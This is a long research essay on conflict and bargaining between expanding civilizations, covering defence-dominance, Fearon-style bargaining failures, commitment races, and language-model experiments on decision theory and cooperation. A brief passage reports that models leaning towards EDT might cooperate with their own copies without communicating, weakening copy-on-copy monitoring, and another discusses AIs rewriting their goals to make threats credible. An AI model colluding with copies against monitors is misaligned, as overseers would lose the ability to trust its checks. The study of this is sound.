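Distance provides most of the protection, but some wars would be fought at close range. Anders Sandberg told 80,000 Hours in 2023 that, by his own calculations for an unfinished book, the lasers of a single Dyson sphere could boil planets many light years away but would have little hope of hitting spacecraft that moved at random. Some papers have argued that humanity should stay on Earth because offence wins in space. Sandberg replied that offence wins against planets but not against things that can move. He thinks Earth orbit is dangerous because everything there is close together, while the largest scales should be very peaceful.

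Two factions around stars 10 light years apart would see each other with a delay of only 10 years. A habitat that changed its velocity by 100 metres a second could be 63 million kilometres off course when a beam arrived, but a laser with the power of one Sun could cover the whole region where the habitat might be at about 22 times the intensity of sunlight. Millidge thinks defenders would keep only a small advantage at this range. Expanding civilizations that reached the same galaxy at about the same time would fight at such distances, before either had prepared.

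Self-replicating machines could also let an attacker strike from nearby. A probe that landed unnoticed could use local material to build factories and then weapons, and attack with a delay of centuries instead of millions of years. If each probe had a one-in-a-billion chance of getting established, a trillion probes would create about a thousand footholds. The defender would have to find nearly all of them while under bombardment.

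Millidge leaves out espionage, computer attacks and persuasion. He expects defenders to win in cyberspace because cryptography favours them, and he assumes that each side is a unified AI civilization that constantly corrects its own errors. Sandberg worries more about these methods than about explosions. He argues that an attacker needs less energy the more it knows about its target, and that one who knew exactly what an enemy believed could win it over with a letter. A message also travels at the speed of light and doesn't need precise aim, but the recipient must be willing to read it. Refusing to run or even decode alien signals would therefore be an easy defence, though it would also rule out negotiation.

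Some attackers might not care about profit. Sandberg's example is a civilization that wants to prevent suffering and thinks its neighbour is causing a lot of it. Such an attacker could keep up a bombardment indefinitely, and it would be satisfied with a ruined galaxy that no conqueror would want. Wiblin answers that a war this conspicuous might provoke others to intervene, and that trade might achieve the same goal with fewer resources. (Rational civilizations might also fight because they misjudge each other or cannot trust a settlement.)

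The assumption about technology is the hardest to check. Faster-than-light travel would remove the delays on which the whole analysis depends. Physicists have also discussed false vacuum decay, in which empty space would collapse into a more stable state and destroy everything inside a bubble growing at the speed of light. Nobody knows whether this can happen or whether anyone could trigger it, but scattering within a galaxy would not protect a civilization from it. Sandberg notes that even this disaster would be local, because the expansion of space would carry distant regions away too fast for the bubble to reach them.

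### Earth's exposure

Humanity has none of the defender's advantages. It lives on one planet with a predictable orbit, and Millidge thinks an advanced civilization in a nearby galaxy could have detected life here hundreds of millions of years ago. He takes Earth's survival as some evidence that no such civilization destroys every planet with life that it finds. Wiblin adds that an attack in the next 1,000 years is unlikely because none has come in the past billion years.

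This evidence is weaker than it looks, because nobody would be here to notice if an attack had succeeded. It also provides little information about attackers who wait for signs of technology, because light from human industry must reach them before a beam can travel back. Observers in Andromeda now see Earth as it was 2.5 million years ago, and a laser fired in response to today's cities would not arrive for another 5 million years. Human industry has been visible for only about 200 years, so for the next thousand years an attack provoked by it could come only from within about 600 light years.

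Wiblin suggests that humanity could place backups in random orbits around the Solar System within 1,000 years. These backups would help against a weapon powered by a single star, but a beam of 10³⁵ watts could cover everything out to Neptune at more than a million times the intensity of sunlight. Protection from a hostile galaxy would require habitats light years from the Sun, which is closer to Millidge's advice to move some of civilization into interstellar space.

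### The permanence of first settlement

If defence dominates, Wiblin expects each galaxy to belong to whoever settled it first. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* makes the same point about star systems. Their owners might trade some or give them away, but the final distribution would still depend heavily on the initial distribution.

The character of the first AI-led expansion from Earth would then matter a great deal, because nobody could easily undo its mistakes. Good aliens who arrived later could not dislodge a misaligned AI. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), Will MacAskill lists lasting defence-dominance among the developments that could let values chosen this century persist. He argues that if extinction deserves special attention because its effects last, so do some changes in who controls the future.

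Defence-dominance would protect cruel civilizations as well as kind ones. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) warns that a single rogue star system could create vast suffering that its neighbours could not stop. It proposes that every probe leaving the Solar System carry a superintelligent guardian, which would keep overwhelming power in the new colony and enforce a short list of prohibitions. But a flaw shared by all the guardians would affect every colony at once. Forethought would probably oppose the proposal without strong guarantees that the guardians would enforce only that list.

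Millidge concludes that early civilizations should settle quickly, since latecomers can't take occupied territory. But even on Matolcsi's higher figure, a decade's delay would lose only a ten-millionth of the reachable universe. So the permanence of settlement is a much stronger reason to get the first expansion right than to start it soon. *How to make the future better* suggests delaying widespread settlement to keep options open.

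The decisive contest might happen before any ship leaves for another star. According to *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, whoever first starts building a Dyson swarm from asteroids could have about five times a rival's energy after some 36 years, and could use it to destroy the rival's swarm. A commenter replied that competitors with the same technology would not wait long enough to fall that far behind. Distance would give little protection to a competitor that did, because light crosses the inner Solar System in minutes.

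## Conflict and bargaining at first contact

A war between two expanding civilizations would waste resources on both sides, so each should prefer a settlement worth at least as much to it as fighting. Whether they could reach one depends partly on how they met.

Hanson and his colleagues put first contact at least 200 million years away. By then, a frontier that had advanced at half the speed of light would be 100 million light years from home, too far for an outpost to wait for instructions. The other civilization's nearest outpost might be only a few light years away, so the two could talk far more easily than either could with its own government. The outposts would have to negotiate under whatever authority they had brought with them, with no shared language, no history of dealings and no court to enforce an agreement.

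### Why rational sides might fight

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives the standard account of how bargaining fails. Because both sides lose something by fighting, both would be better off reaching the same outcome without it. To explain a war between rational sides, we therefore have to explain what stopped them from agreeing beforehand.

Suppose two sides want a prize worth 100, war would do 20 worth of damage to each, and each has a 50% chance of winning it all. Each side can then expect 50 − 20, or 30, from war. Neither will accept less than 30, but any split from 30–70 to 70–30 is at least as good for both as fighting.

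Suppose each side believes it has a 75% chance of winning. Each then expects 55 from war and demands at least that much. The demands add up to 110, so no split can satisfy both, even though war would leave them with only 60 between them. If each side would lose 20 by fighting, as here, agreement is possible as long as the two estimates add up to no more than 140%. If each would lose only 5, the limit would be 110%, so less destructive wars are harder to avoid.

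Two rational sides with the same information should agree on each side's chances of winning a war. Fearon therefore attributes disagreements about those chances to private information. Talking may not resolve them, because a weak side gains by claiming to be strong. Proving strength can also be dangerous, because much of a galaxy's defence might consist of hidden factories and weapons, and showing them to a rival would reveal where to attack.

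Sides that agree about the odds may still fight if they can't commit to a deal. Suppose that one side's chance of winning a prize worth 100 is 50% today but will rise to 90% once it has built up its forces. Its rival would lose 20 in any war, so the rival can expect 30 from fighting now but −10 from fighting later. The rising side would promise the rival 40 forever, but after the shift it could take everything back, because the rival would rather have nothing than fight. Unless something holds the rising side to its promise, the rival has a reason to attack at once. Long horizons make this worse because galaxies produce value for billions of years, and whatever the rival could collect before the shift would be small by comparison.

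The sides might also fight because the prize is impossible to divide. Fearon finds this explanation less convincing, because they could make payments, take turns or draw lots, as Mafia bosses have apparently done with construction contracts. An AI that wanted all of the prize or nothing would refuse every split, but it should still prefer a coin toss to a war with the same odds. The sides would then need a way to make the loser accept the result, which is a commitment problem again.

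### What AI would change

An AI might be able to show another AI the program that makes its decisions. If it could also prove that this program was in control, it could settle doubts about its intentions and make its promises believable. But inspecting an outpost at the frontier wouldn't show how its home civilization, 100 million light years away, has changed since the probes set out.

*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) argues that an AI might change its own goals to bargain better, provided others could at least partly observe those goals. An AI could make itself want to keep a treaty, which would solve the commitment problem. It could also make itself want to punish anyone who refused its demands.

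Advanced AIs may be capable of credible commitments that humans can't make, according to DiGiovanni, in *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, who includes talks about norms for settling space among the disputes where they might use them. At first contact, a commitment race could be over before either side knew that the other existed. Suppose that civilizations can either stay flexible or bind all their probes to demand 60 of any disputed 100. Our payoffs are:

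| | Neighbour stayed flexible | Neighbour bound itself |
|---|---|---|
| We stayed flexible | 50 | 40 |
| We bound ourselves | 60 | 30 (war) |

Binding ourselves is the better choice if the chance that the neighbour has bound itself is below one half. If every civilization reasons this way, the stable result is that half of them bind themselves, and a quarter of all meetings end in war because both sides are bound. On Earth, a country can usually see that a rival has committed itself first and back down, but civilizations that launched their probes millions of years before detecting each other cannot.

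Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) point out in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* that a war we would consider costly may not be costly by the AIs' own standards. Spite is the clearest case. Suppose that in the original example each side subtracts half of the other's holdings from the value of its own. With even odds, each would now insist on about 43 instead of 30. Talks would fail once both sides put their own chances of winning above 57%, whereas without spite they could still agree at 70%. If each subtracted all of the other's holdings, only an exactly equal split would satisfy both, and any optimism about winning would lead to war.

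### Threats

A civilization can also try to profit by threatening harm. Suppose it demands 10 from a neighbour and threatens damage that would cost the neighbour 50 and itself 2. If it would carry out the threat after a refusal, the threat is worth making when the chance that the neighbour gives in is more than one in six. A neighbour known to refuse every demand would therefore be safe from such threats, but a civilization can't establish that reputation with strangers before it meets them. If the threatener has bound itself to carry out its threats, it will do the damage after a refusal even though it no longer gains anything by it.

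The neighbour then loses 10 by giving in or 50 by refusing, and would have lost nothing if the two had never met. Contact could therefore be worse than isolation, although it also makes trade possible. Strong defences would not fully protect a civilization that cares about what happens throughout the universe. The other side could threaten to do something in its own galaxies solely because that civilization would hate it.

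### Whether to strike first

The best-known argument about first contact recommends attacking before any bargaining starts. It takes its name from Liu Cixin's 2008 novel *The Dark Forest*, in which civilizations hide like hunters and shoot whatever they find. Korhonen (2013), in *MAD with aliens?*, uses the history of nuclear deterrence to argue that unprovoked attacks would be rare. Dam (2026), in *First Attack, Final Offensive*, studies the same decision when nobody knows who else is nearby. Borisenko (2026), in *Strategy for the Search for Communicative Benevolent Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, expects a cooperative network to prevail. They disagree largely because they start from different assumptions:

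| | Players | What they gain or lose | Result | Assumption behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark forest | Two civilizations | Each risks destruction if it waits | Strike first | No trusted communication and no third parties |
| Korhonen | Attacker, victim and possible witnesses | Attack may bring security or retaliation | Unprovoked attacks are rare | No attack is sure to destroy everyone |
| Dam | An agent, one it has located, and any it hasn't | Expected survival time | The located agent alone can't settle the choice | Nobody knows who else is there |
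| Borisenko | Many peaceful civilizations and a few hostile ones | Long-term survival and useful information | Cooperation prevails | No resources worth fighting over |

In the dark forest argument, a civilization can have reason to attack another without any malice. Suppose peace is worth 100 to each side, a side that strikes gets 80 whatever the other does, and a side that waits and is struck gets 0. Peace is best for both, but a side that sees more than a 20% chance of being struck does better on average by striking. Each side also knows that the other is making this calculation, which gives it more reason to expect a strike.

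Dam reviews several formal models of conflict at first contact. In 2018, Karim Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis applied a two-player Cold War game to first contact and found that attacking was the less risky choice, though they warned that this conclusion might be premature. In 2024, Kuusela and Roy found that a strong civilization may attack a growing one whose intentions it doubts because it fears being overtaken. This resembles Fearon's commitment problem. But in Kuusela and Roy's model, attacks arrive instantly and always destroy a weaker target, and neither would be true of a war between galaxies.

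In Korhonen's model, an attacker escapes punishment only if it identifies every important target, hits them all, permanently destroys the victim's ability to retaliate, and leaves no witnesses able and willing to punish it. An attacker that is 95% sure of each condition runs an 18.5% risk of punishment (1 − 0.95⁴), and one that is 90% sure runs a 34% risk. A few survivors would be enough to make the victim dangerous again. Korhonen calculates that 5,000 people multiplying at 1% a year would number seven billion in little more than 700 years. The correct figure is about 1,400 years, which is still very short on a galactic scale.

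Korhonen's formula leaves out the danger of doing nothing. An attacker that believed its neighbour had a 30% chance of one day destroying it might accept an 18.5% risk of punishment. His argument therefore applies best to attackers with little to fear from waiting. He also assumes that technology eventually stops making civilizations much less vulnerable, so that no defence is perfect.

Dam assumes much less about the other players. In one example, an agent has located an enemy that is certain to attack it at every later step, with a 99% chance of success each time. A first strike has a 90% chance of eliminating the enemy. If nobody else is involved, the agent can expect to survive for 2.63 of three steps by striking and 1.91 by doing nothing. But unseen agents might eliminate the enemy anyway, then help the agent if it had held back or attack it if it had struck. Striking is better under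 every possible belief about them only if the chance that any of them acts is at most 44.5%. If the agent looks 200 steps ahead instead of two, the limit falls to 3.9%.

An agent with definite views about the unseen agents could still prefer to strike when the chance that they act is 60%, so the result doesn't show that striking is a mistake. Dam's theorem counts equally against advice to hold back if that advice rests only on facts about the located agent. The theorem leaves more room for cooperation when the agent can rule out help from strangers. In that case, the limit for attacking a known enemy over 200 steps rises to 47.4%, while the limit for collaborating with a known partner over 60 steps rises from 45.9% to 85%.

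Borisenko argues, without a formal game model, that planets have nothing to fight over because moving materials between stars takes more resources than it returns. On this view, planets mostly exchange information, and the rare aggressor faces all the others together. Borisenko cites Korhonen for the strength of this collective defence, but Korhonen thought allies would usually be too far away to help against a surprise attack, even if they had good reason to punish the attacker afterwards. The claim that there is nothing to fight over also fails at a frontier, where two civilizations could each settle the same unclaimed galaxies by sending a few self-replicating probes.

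The case for striking first is weakest in the kind of meeting that the grabby aliens model predicts. A surprise attack could not destroy a civilization spread over thousands of galaxies, and it would leave survivors and witnesses almost everywhere. Failed bargains and threats are the more serious danger, since they can do great damage even if neither side can eliminate the other.

### What people could do now

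Avoiding spite looks like the most straightforward aim, because spite gains an AI little and may harm everyone else a great deal. In unpublished research described in its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025*, the Center on Long-Term Risk, which works on preventing extreme suffering caused by advanced AI, investigated whether training models on zero-sum games makes them spiteful in general. If it does, developers could change the mix of games and reward models for reaching agreements that benefit both players.

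The group's other main project concerns safe Pareto improvements. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* defines these as changes to the parties' bargaining strategies that leave all of them better off, whatever strategies they started with. In the example of civilizations that bind themselves to demand 60, two that clashed could draw lots instead of fighting. Each would then expect 50 rather than 30, without having to give up its demand in advance or agree on what was fair.

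Even so, a civilization might refuse to replace war with drawing lots. Under that arrangement, committing to demand 60 is worth 10 more to a civilization than staying flexible, whatever its neighbour does. A civilization might keep the risk of war to discourage such demands. The Center on Long-Term Risk lists this incentive to demand more as one of three obstacles, along with the wish to signal aggressiveness and the problem of choosing among different improvements. It is drafting policies for AI companies that would make AIs more likely to adopt the idea, and is studying how promoting it could backfire.

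Finnveden's warning against premature commitments also applies to probes. Probes should carry general aims and the authority to make deals, rather than a fixed demand, so that they can still negotiate. They would also need a way to accept new instructions from home, though a rival might learn to forge those instructions.

Whether to broadcast is a more immediate question. *Would contact with extraterrestrials benefit or harm humanity?* points out that radio signals have been leaking from Earth for about a century, so anyone within 100 light years could have noticed. Korhonen considers deliberate messages fairly safe, because a paranoid listener would have to suspect that they were bait from a stronger civilization. He is more worried about interstellar probes. At half the speed of light, a one-tonne probe carries the energy of 3.3 gigatons of TNT, about half the yield of the world's nuclear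 arsenal, so the inhabitants of a planet in its path could easily mistake it for a weapon.

The bait argument would offer little reassurance if the listener had been watching Earth for a million years and knew how recently our technology appeared. We can't recall a message once we send it, and we lose little by waiting until we understand the risks better. Meanwhile, we can listen without revealing our position. Borisenko calculates that if the laser beacons he expects exist, a telescope only 24 centimetres wide could detect them from 50 light years away.

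### Whether the work would last

Any trait that developers give AI this century would have to last at least 200 million years to affect first contact with aliens. If the trait had a 1% chance of disappearing every million years, it would have a 13% chance of lasting that long and about a one in 23,000 chance of lasting a billion years. Its chances could be much better in an AI that copied its goals perfectly and resisted any change. Developers' work on these traits is therefore likely to last only if some AI fixes its values early and keeps them.

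Even that may not be enough. If Miller and colleagues are right, an AI may rewrite its goals whenever doing so would help it bargain. It might drop a spiteful tendency that kept ruining deals, or adopt one to make its threats more convincing.

Present work on bargaining theory is the least likely to affect first contact, since a civilization without a good theory would have hundreds of millions of years to develop one. More time may not fix spite or irreversible commitments, because an AI that enjoys harming its rivals may see no reason to stop, and one that has made an irreversible commitment cannot back out of it. If any present work affects first contact, it will probably be work that prevents these two mistakes.

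The chance of that seems small, but the work is useful much sooner. AIs built by rival companies and countries may soon have to bargain with each other on Earth, and the same traits could cause a war here within decades.

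## Experiments with language models

Researchers can present these ideas to language models and record how they respond, though no experiment can show whether aliens or simulators exist. Several of the cosmic arguments depend on how future AI would reason. For example, an AI that follows causal decision theory (CDT) would usually see no reason to cooperate with distant civilizations, while one that follows evidential decision theory (EDT) might.

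### Understanding a theory and agreeing with it

In 2024 Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of multiple-choice questions about Newcomb's problem and similar cases where an agent's choice is evidence about what a predictor or a copy has done. The current version, DTBench, has 537 questions. According to Epoch AI, a research organization, 407 of them test capability and have objectively correct answers, such as what causal decision theory would recommend. The other 130 test attitude, for example whether the model recommends taking one box. Random guessing scores 40% on the capability questions. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, gets 98% of them right.

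Among the models tested in 2024, those with higher capability scores agreed with EDT more often. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* (2026) reports that taking one box also correlated with higher scores on general ability tests. Perhaps all models share a bias towards EDT and the better ones apply it more accurately. The dataset's creators checked this by comparing models that understood a particular scenario equally well, and found that those with higher overall capability scores were still more likely to favour EDT in that scenario.

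Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 reports the same pattern in newer Claude models. It also reports that a given model agrees with EDT more often when it does more computation before answering. Differences in training text alone can't explain that, though a model that thinks for longer may also recall more of what it has read.

It is still unclear why more capable models tend to reject CDT's answers. The correlation between capability and rejecting those answers is 0.97 among Anthropic's models, 0.55 among OpenAI's and 0.8 across all developers. One suggestion is that Anthropic's training data includes more text influenced by LessWrong, a forum where many users reject CDT, and that other companies then train on Claude's output. The cause matters for cooperation at a distance because, if thinking clearly about these problems leads minds away from CDT, distant civilizations may well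 have rejected it too. The models' answers aren't evidence about aliens if the models absorbed the view from a forum.

The models may be moving towards functional decision theory (FDT) rather than EDT. FDT, a relative of updateless decision theory, recommends choosing as if one were setting the output of one's reasoning wherever that reasoning occurs, including inside a predictor. It agrees with EDT on nearly every question in the dataset. Anthropic looked at 102 transcripts in which Claude Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, worked out what FDT or a similar theory would recommend. In 90 of them, the model concluded that FDT and EDT agreed, and it always chose the answer they shared. In the other 12, it concluded that they disagreed, and it chose FDT's answer ten times.

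In one of those disagreements, Mythos 5 refused to pay $100 million demanded in a letter from a perfect predictor. The predictor sends the letter only if there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or if there is a scandal, which will cost the agent $150 million, and the agent will refuse. EDT recommends paying, because everyone who receives the letter and pays turns out to have no scandal. But paying doesn't prevent scandals. An agent with a policy of paying loses $100 million when there is no scandal, and still loses $150 million when there is one.

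Small changes in wording can affect a model's choices as much as the decision theory it endorses. When researchers asked Fable 5 which decision theory was correct, it named functional decision theory (FDT) in all 100 runs. Yet in an informal test, it took both boxes in Newcomb's problem, contrary to FDT, until the tester asked it to ignore what most philosophers think.

Some attitude questions also measure more than one thing. A member of the dataset team gives an example in the comments on *Opus 4.7 Part 1* (2026), a review of an earlier system card. An AI assistant notices that a program will make another AI behave more as CDT recommends, and the model has to say whether the assistant must warn the programmer. Claude Opus 4.7 said no all four times. This counts as a CDT answer, although someone could reject CDT and still think a warning unnecessary.

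The dataset also contains few cases like counterfactual mugging, where an updateless agent and a follower of EDT would choose differently, so it provides little evidence about whether an AI would keep a bargain after learning that it was on the losing side. An AI that had spared humans in case it was in a simulation would face that choice if it learned that it wasn't.

### Cooperation with similar models

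In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play a prisoner's dilemma and told them how similar they were to the other player, from 0% to 100%. Suppose each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone cooperator gets 0. A model might take 70% similarity to mean that the other player has a 70% chance of making the same choice and otherwise defects. Cooperating is then worth 1.4 on average, and defecting is worth 1. On this reasoning, cooperating is better whenever the similarity is above 50%.

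Six of the nine models followed roughly the same pattern. They always defected at 0% similarity, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected even at 100%, often because it treated the other player's choice as outside its control. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of runs at 80% similarity but in none at higher levels. These details are uncertain because there were only ten runs at each level.

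In their written reasoning, the models almost always cited their own payoff and seldom the total for both players. They seem to have cooperated to increase their own payoff, which is also how ECL is supposed to work.

However, the models were bad at distinguishing which similarities matter. Kundu and colleagues told five of them that their similarity score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 treated the score as noise, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when it was 100%.

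The models also overestimated how alike they were. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, their answers differed so much that the models nearly always defected when shown the measured similarity. They scored 1.02 on average, barely more than the 1 that each gets when both defect. When they judged the similarity themselves, after reading each other's answers and explanations, they scored 1.62.

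The mistake helped in these games because both players made it. But a model that treats almost anything that can explain its reasoning as similar to itself might make sacrifices for distant agents whose choices are unrelated to its own. Someone on Earth could also exploit the model by giving it a made-up similarity score. Cooperation was much harder to achieve in a game with more than two players, and ECL relies on enormous numbers of them.

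According to Anthropic, a more immediate danger is that models that lean towards EDT might cooperate with their own copies without communicating, which could make it harder to use one copy to monitor another.

### Training that rewards defection

Training can push a model towards CDT without anyone intending it. In a 2026 experiment, researchers trained Kimi K2.6 on prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. Two cooperators earned 1 point each and two defectors earned 0, while a lone defector earned 2 and its partner lost 1. Kimi produced 16 answers to each prompt. The researchers scored each answer by its average result against the other 15, then reinforced those that beat the group's average.

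If 12 of the 16 answers are to cooperate, each cooperating answer faces 11 cooperators and 4 defectors and averages about 0.47. Each defecting answer faces 12 cooperators and 3 defectors and averages 1.6. Training therefore strengthens defection, even though a group that always cooperates averages 1 and one that always defects averages 0.

Practice in simple games changed Kimi's views on abstract philosophy. After 70 steps, the model was 3.4 times as likely to say that CDT was the correct decision theory. Its answers to 24 of the attitude questions in DTBench changed from EDT to CDT, and only 2 changed the other way.

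The researchers designed the training to produce the effect with little training, and companies are unlikely to use games this close to the textbook case. The pressure towards CDT may be much weaker in ordinary training with several agents, and developers might easily reverse it. But developers may also do far more of that training than the researchers did. Finnveden advises leaving questions of decision theory to a later, wiser civilization. The Kimi result complicates this, because an AI may acquire a decision theory from its training even if nobody tries to give it one.

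### Instructions to respect cosmic norms

*Cosmic Host Moral Parliament*, a 2026 project, tested whether written instructions could make models follow the norms of Bostrom's cosmic host. It started with a 37-clause imitation of Anthropic's published constitution for Claude. Language models, mostly versions of Claude, then helped rewrite it from six moral viewpoints, including Kantian ethics and the cosmic host's, and merge the results. One resulting constitution expressed 10% credence in the host, and another expressed 90%. A separate document contained only abstract advice about choosing policies that all similar agents could adopt, with no mention of aliens, simulations or human welfare.

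The models read one of these documents, or none, and then responded to 30 scenarios, usually three times each. Language models wrote the scenarios, drawing on science fiction, fantasy and indigenous myths. Each scenario offered a choice between putting human welfare first, reducing suffering and following cosmic norms.

Among the leading commercial models, Google's Gemini models responded most to the documents, and Gemini 3 Flash moved towards cosmic norms more than Gemini 3 Pro did. Without a document, Gemini 3 Pro chose cosmic norms 18% of the time. That share rose to 35% with the 90% credence document, fell by 15 points with the 10% one, and rose by 25 points with the abstract one. Google retired Gemini 3 Pro in March 2026. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, chose cosmic norms less often without a document, and its share rose by 12 points with the 90% document and 26 points with the abstract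 one.

OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 mostly chose to reduce suffering, and without a document they chose cosmic norms at most 11% of the time. The 90% document made GPT-5.1 less likely to choose them and had little effect on GPT-5.4. Three Claude models reacted to the same document in different ways:

| Model | Human welfare | Reducing suffering | Cosmic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −18 points | +15 points | +4 points |
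| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −14 points | +5 points | +10 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −3 points | No change | +3 points |

The effect of the abstract document suggests that Gemini was responding to the reasoning and not just to talk of aliens. But the 90% document also contained a rule, missing from the abstract one, that put preventing severe suffering above everything else. In a scenario with trillions of suffering simulated minds, that rule led several models to reject the cosmic option, so its absence could explain part of the difference. A useful check would be to test a document of the same length and structure with its reasoning scrambled.

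The project also gave the models 81 attitude questions from the 2024 dataset. Reading the 90% document moved their answers towards EDT by these amounts:

- Gemini 3 Pro: 29 points
- Gemini 3 Flash: 20 points
- Claude Opus 4.5: 12 points
- GPT-5.1: 6 points

Opus 4.5 therefore moved some way towards EDT but hardly changed its view of cosmic norms. One version of OLMo 3.1, an open model, chose cosmic norms 7 points more often while moving towards CDT. For these models, as for people, agreeing with EDT is a separate step from deferring to a cosmic host.

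All these results come from small samples. Three runs of 30 scenarios give 90 answers, so the 3-point change in Opus 4.6 is about three answers. Gemini 3 Pro's 17-point change is about 15 answers. But repeated runs of the same scenario tend to give similar answers, so five or six scenarios could account for the whole change.

It is also hard to tell whether a model has adopted a document's outlook or is playing the part the document describes. Sometimes the model may have misread the document. In two panel discussions with other models, Gemini 3 Pro insisted that the 10% document expressed high confidence in the host, although the others quoted the actual figure.

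Instructions in a prompt also compete with what a model learned in training. When two copies of Claude Opus 4.1 debated Bostrom's draft, the one told to be slightly more sympathetic to it had given up by about the 24th turn. Training a model on such a document might change it more deeply, as the games changed Kimi. The project has also begun searching a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, for patterns of activity that distinguish EDT from CDT reasoning. If changing those patterns also changed how often the model chose cosmic norms, that would be better evidence than the model's own explanations.

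### Simulated civilizations

*What if LLMs Have Different World Views* (Xue, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment, CosmoAgent, in which language models run simulated civilizations. Each civilization has five resources: military capability, technology, production, consumption and storage. Every round, the program multiplies these by a table of growth rates that the model in charge can adjust. At a rate of 1.1, a resource grows 2.6-fold in ten rounds. Civilizations can offer friendship, cooperate, refuse to cooperate or launch a war of annihilation. News takes more rounds to travel between distant civilizations, so each has to act on old information.

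The delay is realistic, but the rules decide in advance much of what such an experiment might be used to find out. Each civilization holds one of three worldviews, pacifism, militarism or isolationism, and a second program rejects decisions that don't fit its worldview. A militarist civilization can change its worldview, but until it does, its aggression comes partly from the rules. The rules also let a victor seize vast resources quickly, which contradicts Millidge's argument that defenders have the advantage between galaxies. Some of the civilizations have names from science fiction, such as the Borg and the Trisolarans, so the models may have drawn on those stories. The design is better suited to studying how language models handle delayed information than to predicting what aliens would do.

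### Advice and conduct

What a model writes about a thought experiment may not predict what it would do with real power. The model may also recognize that it is being tested, and Anthropic accepts that this could have influenced the answer about the predictor's letter.

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied a simpler version of the problem. They asked five leading models about their preferences among 72 possible donation recipients, then looked for signs of those preferences in separate tasks. The models' advice on where to donate closely matched their preferences, with correlations between 0.94 and 0.98. But when the models were told that correct answers to reading questions would earn money for a recipient, two did slightly better for recipients they preferred, one did slightly worse and two showed no clear difference. In longer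 tasks that the models carried out as agents, their preferences had no detectable effect.

If views on decision theory work the same way, a model's answers to Newcomb-like questions predict the advice it would give better than they predict how it would act. That advice could still matter, because people may ask AI systems whether to take ECL or the cosmic host seriously long before any AI controls a galaxy's worth of resources to bargain with.

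## How much weight the arguments deserve

The simplest way to weigh a cosmic argument is to multiply its probability by how much it would change the stakes. Suppose a funder is 99% sure that only Earth matters to her choice, in which case project A does 1 unit of good and project B does none. She gives the other 1% to a view on which the stakes are a million times higher, with B doing a million units of good and A doing none. The expected value of A is then 0.99 units, and that of B is 10,000. A would come out ahead only if she were more than about 99.9999% sure that the second view was false.

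This calculation applies expected utility theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality. But an argument can dominate a decision in this way only if it raises the stakes. For example, a 1% credence that aliens would make perfect use of everything humanity left behind lowers the long-term value of preventing extinction by only 1%. The argument must also favour a different option, because multiplying the value of every project by a million doesn't change their ranking.

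### Tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs

In *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009), an unarmed mugger tries to persuade the mathematician Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet. The wallet holds 10 livres, worth one happy day to Pascal. The mugger claims to have magic powers and offers 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days in return. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will deliver at one in 10 quadrillion. That makes the offer worth 100 happy days on average, so he hands over the wallet.

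Pascal defended himself well earlier in the conversation, when the mugger offered 20,000 livres. He replied that the man probably didn't have that much money, so a bigger promise was also less believable. He lost because he then gave a single probability that the mugger would keep any promise, "however extravagantly generous". He could also have noted that some other stranger might, with equally tiny probability, reward him for keeping his wallet.

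Philosophers call a willingness to take such bets fanaticism. Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, would treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever the payoff. *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* reports that he suggests a threshold of one in 2 quadrillion, though he thinks people may reasonably choose others. Pascal's credence is a fifth of that, so under this threshold he could refuse the bet.

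A rule that ignores every outcome below some probability threshold can be manipulated, because describing an outcome in more detail can push it below the threshold. For example, a dart has zero chance of landing on any exact point of a board, yet it will land somewhere. A more careful version, tail discounting, instead ignores the best and worst ends of the range of outcomes. But it gives strange results near the threshold. Creating 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just below the threshold would be no better than creating one life with a probability just above it. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise rule of this kind leads either to fanatical verdicts or to preferences that run in a circle.

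Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show why no theory escapes cheaply. A dying man holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for ten years with a probability of 99.9%, then for 100 years with a probability 0.1% lower, and so on. Each swap looks like an excellent deal. After 50,000 of them the man holds a ticket for 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ years that has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and he dies that night. A theory of value must therefore do one of the following:

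- accept the whole series, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness;
- reject some swap that multiplies the payoff enormously for a trivial increase in risk, which they call timidity;
- deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

Recklessness leads to an obsession with infinite payoffs, because any chance of one beats every finite good. The usual way to be timid is to put a ceiling on value. But then greatly improving hundreds of millions of lives in extreme poverty could count for almost nothing, because remote galaxies flourished long ago and brought total value close to the ceiling. Limiting value in order to stop worrying about the cosmos may therefore make someone's choices depend on it more.

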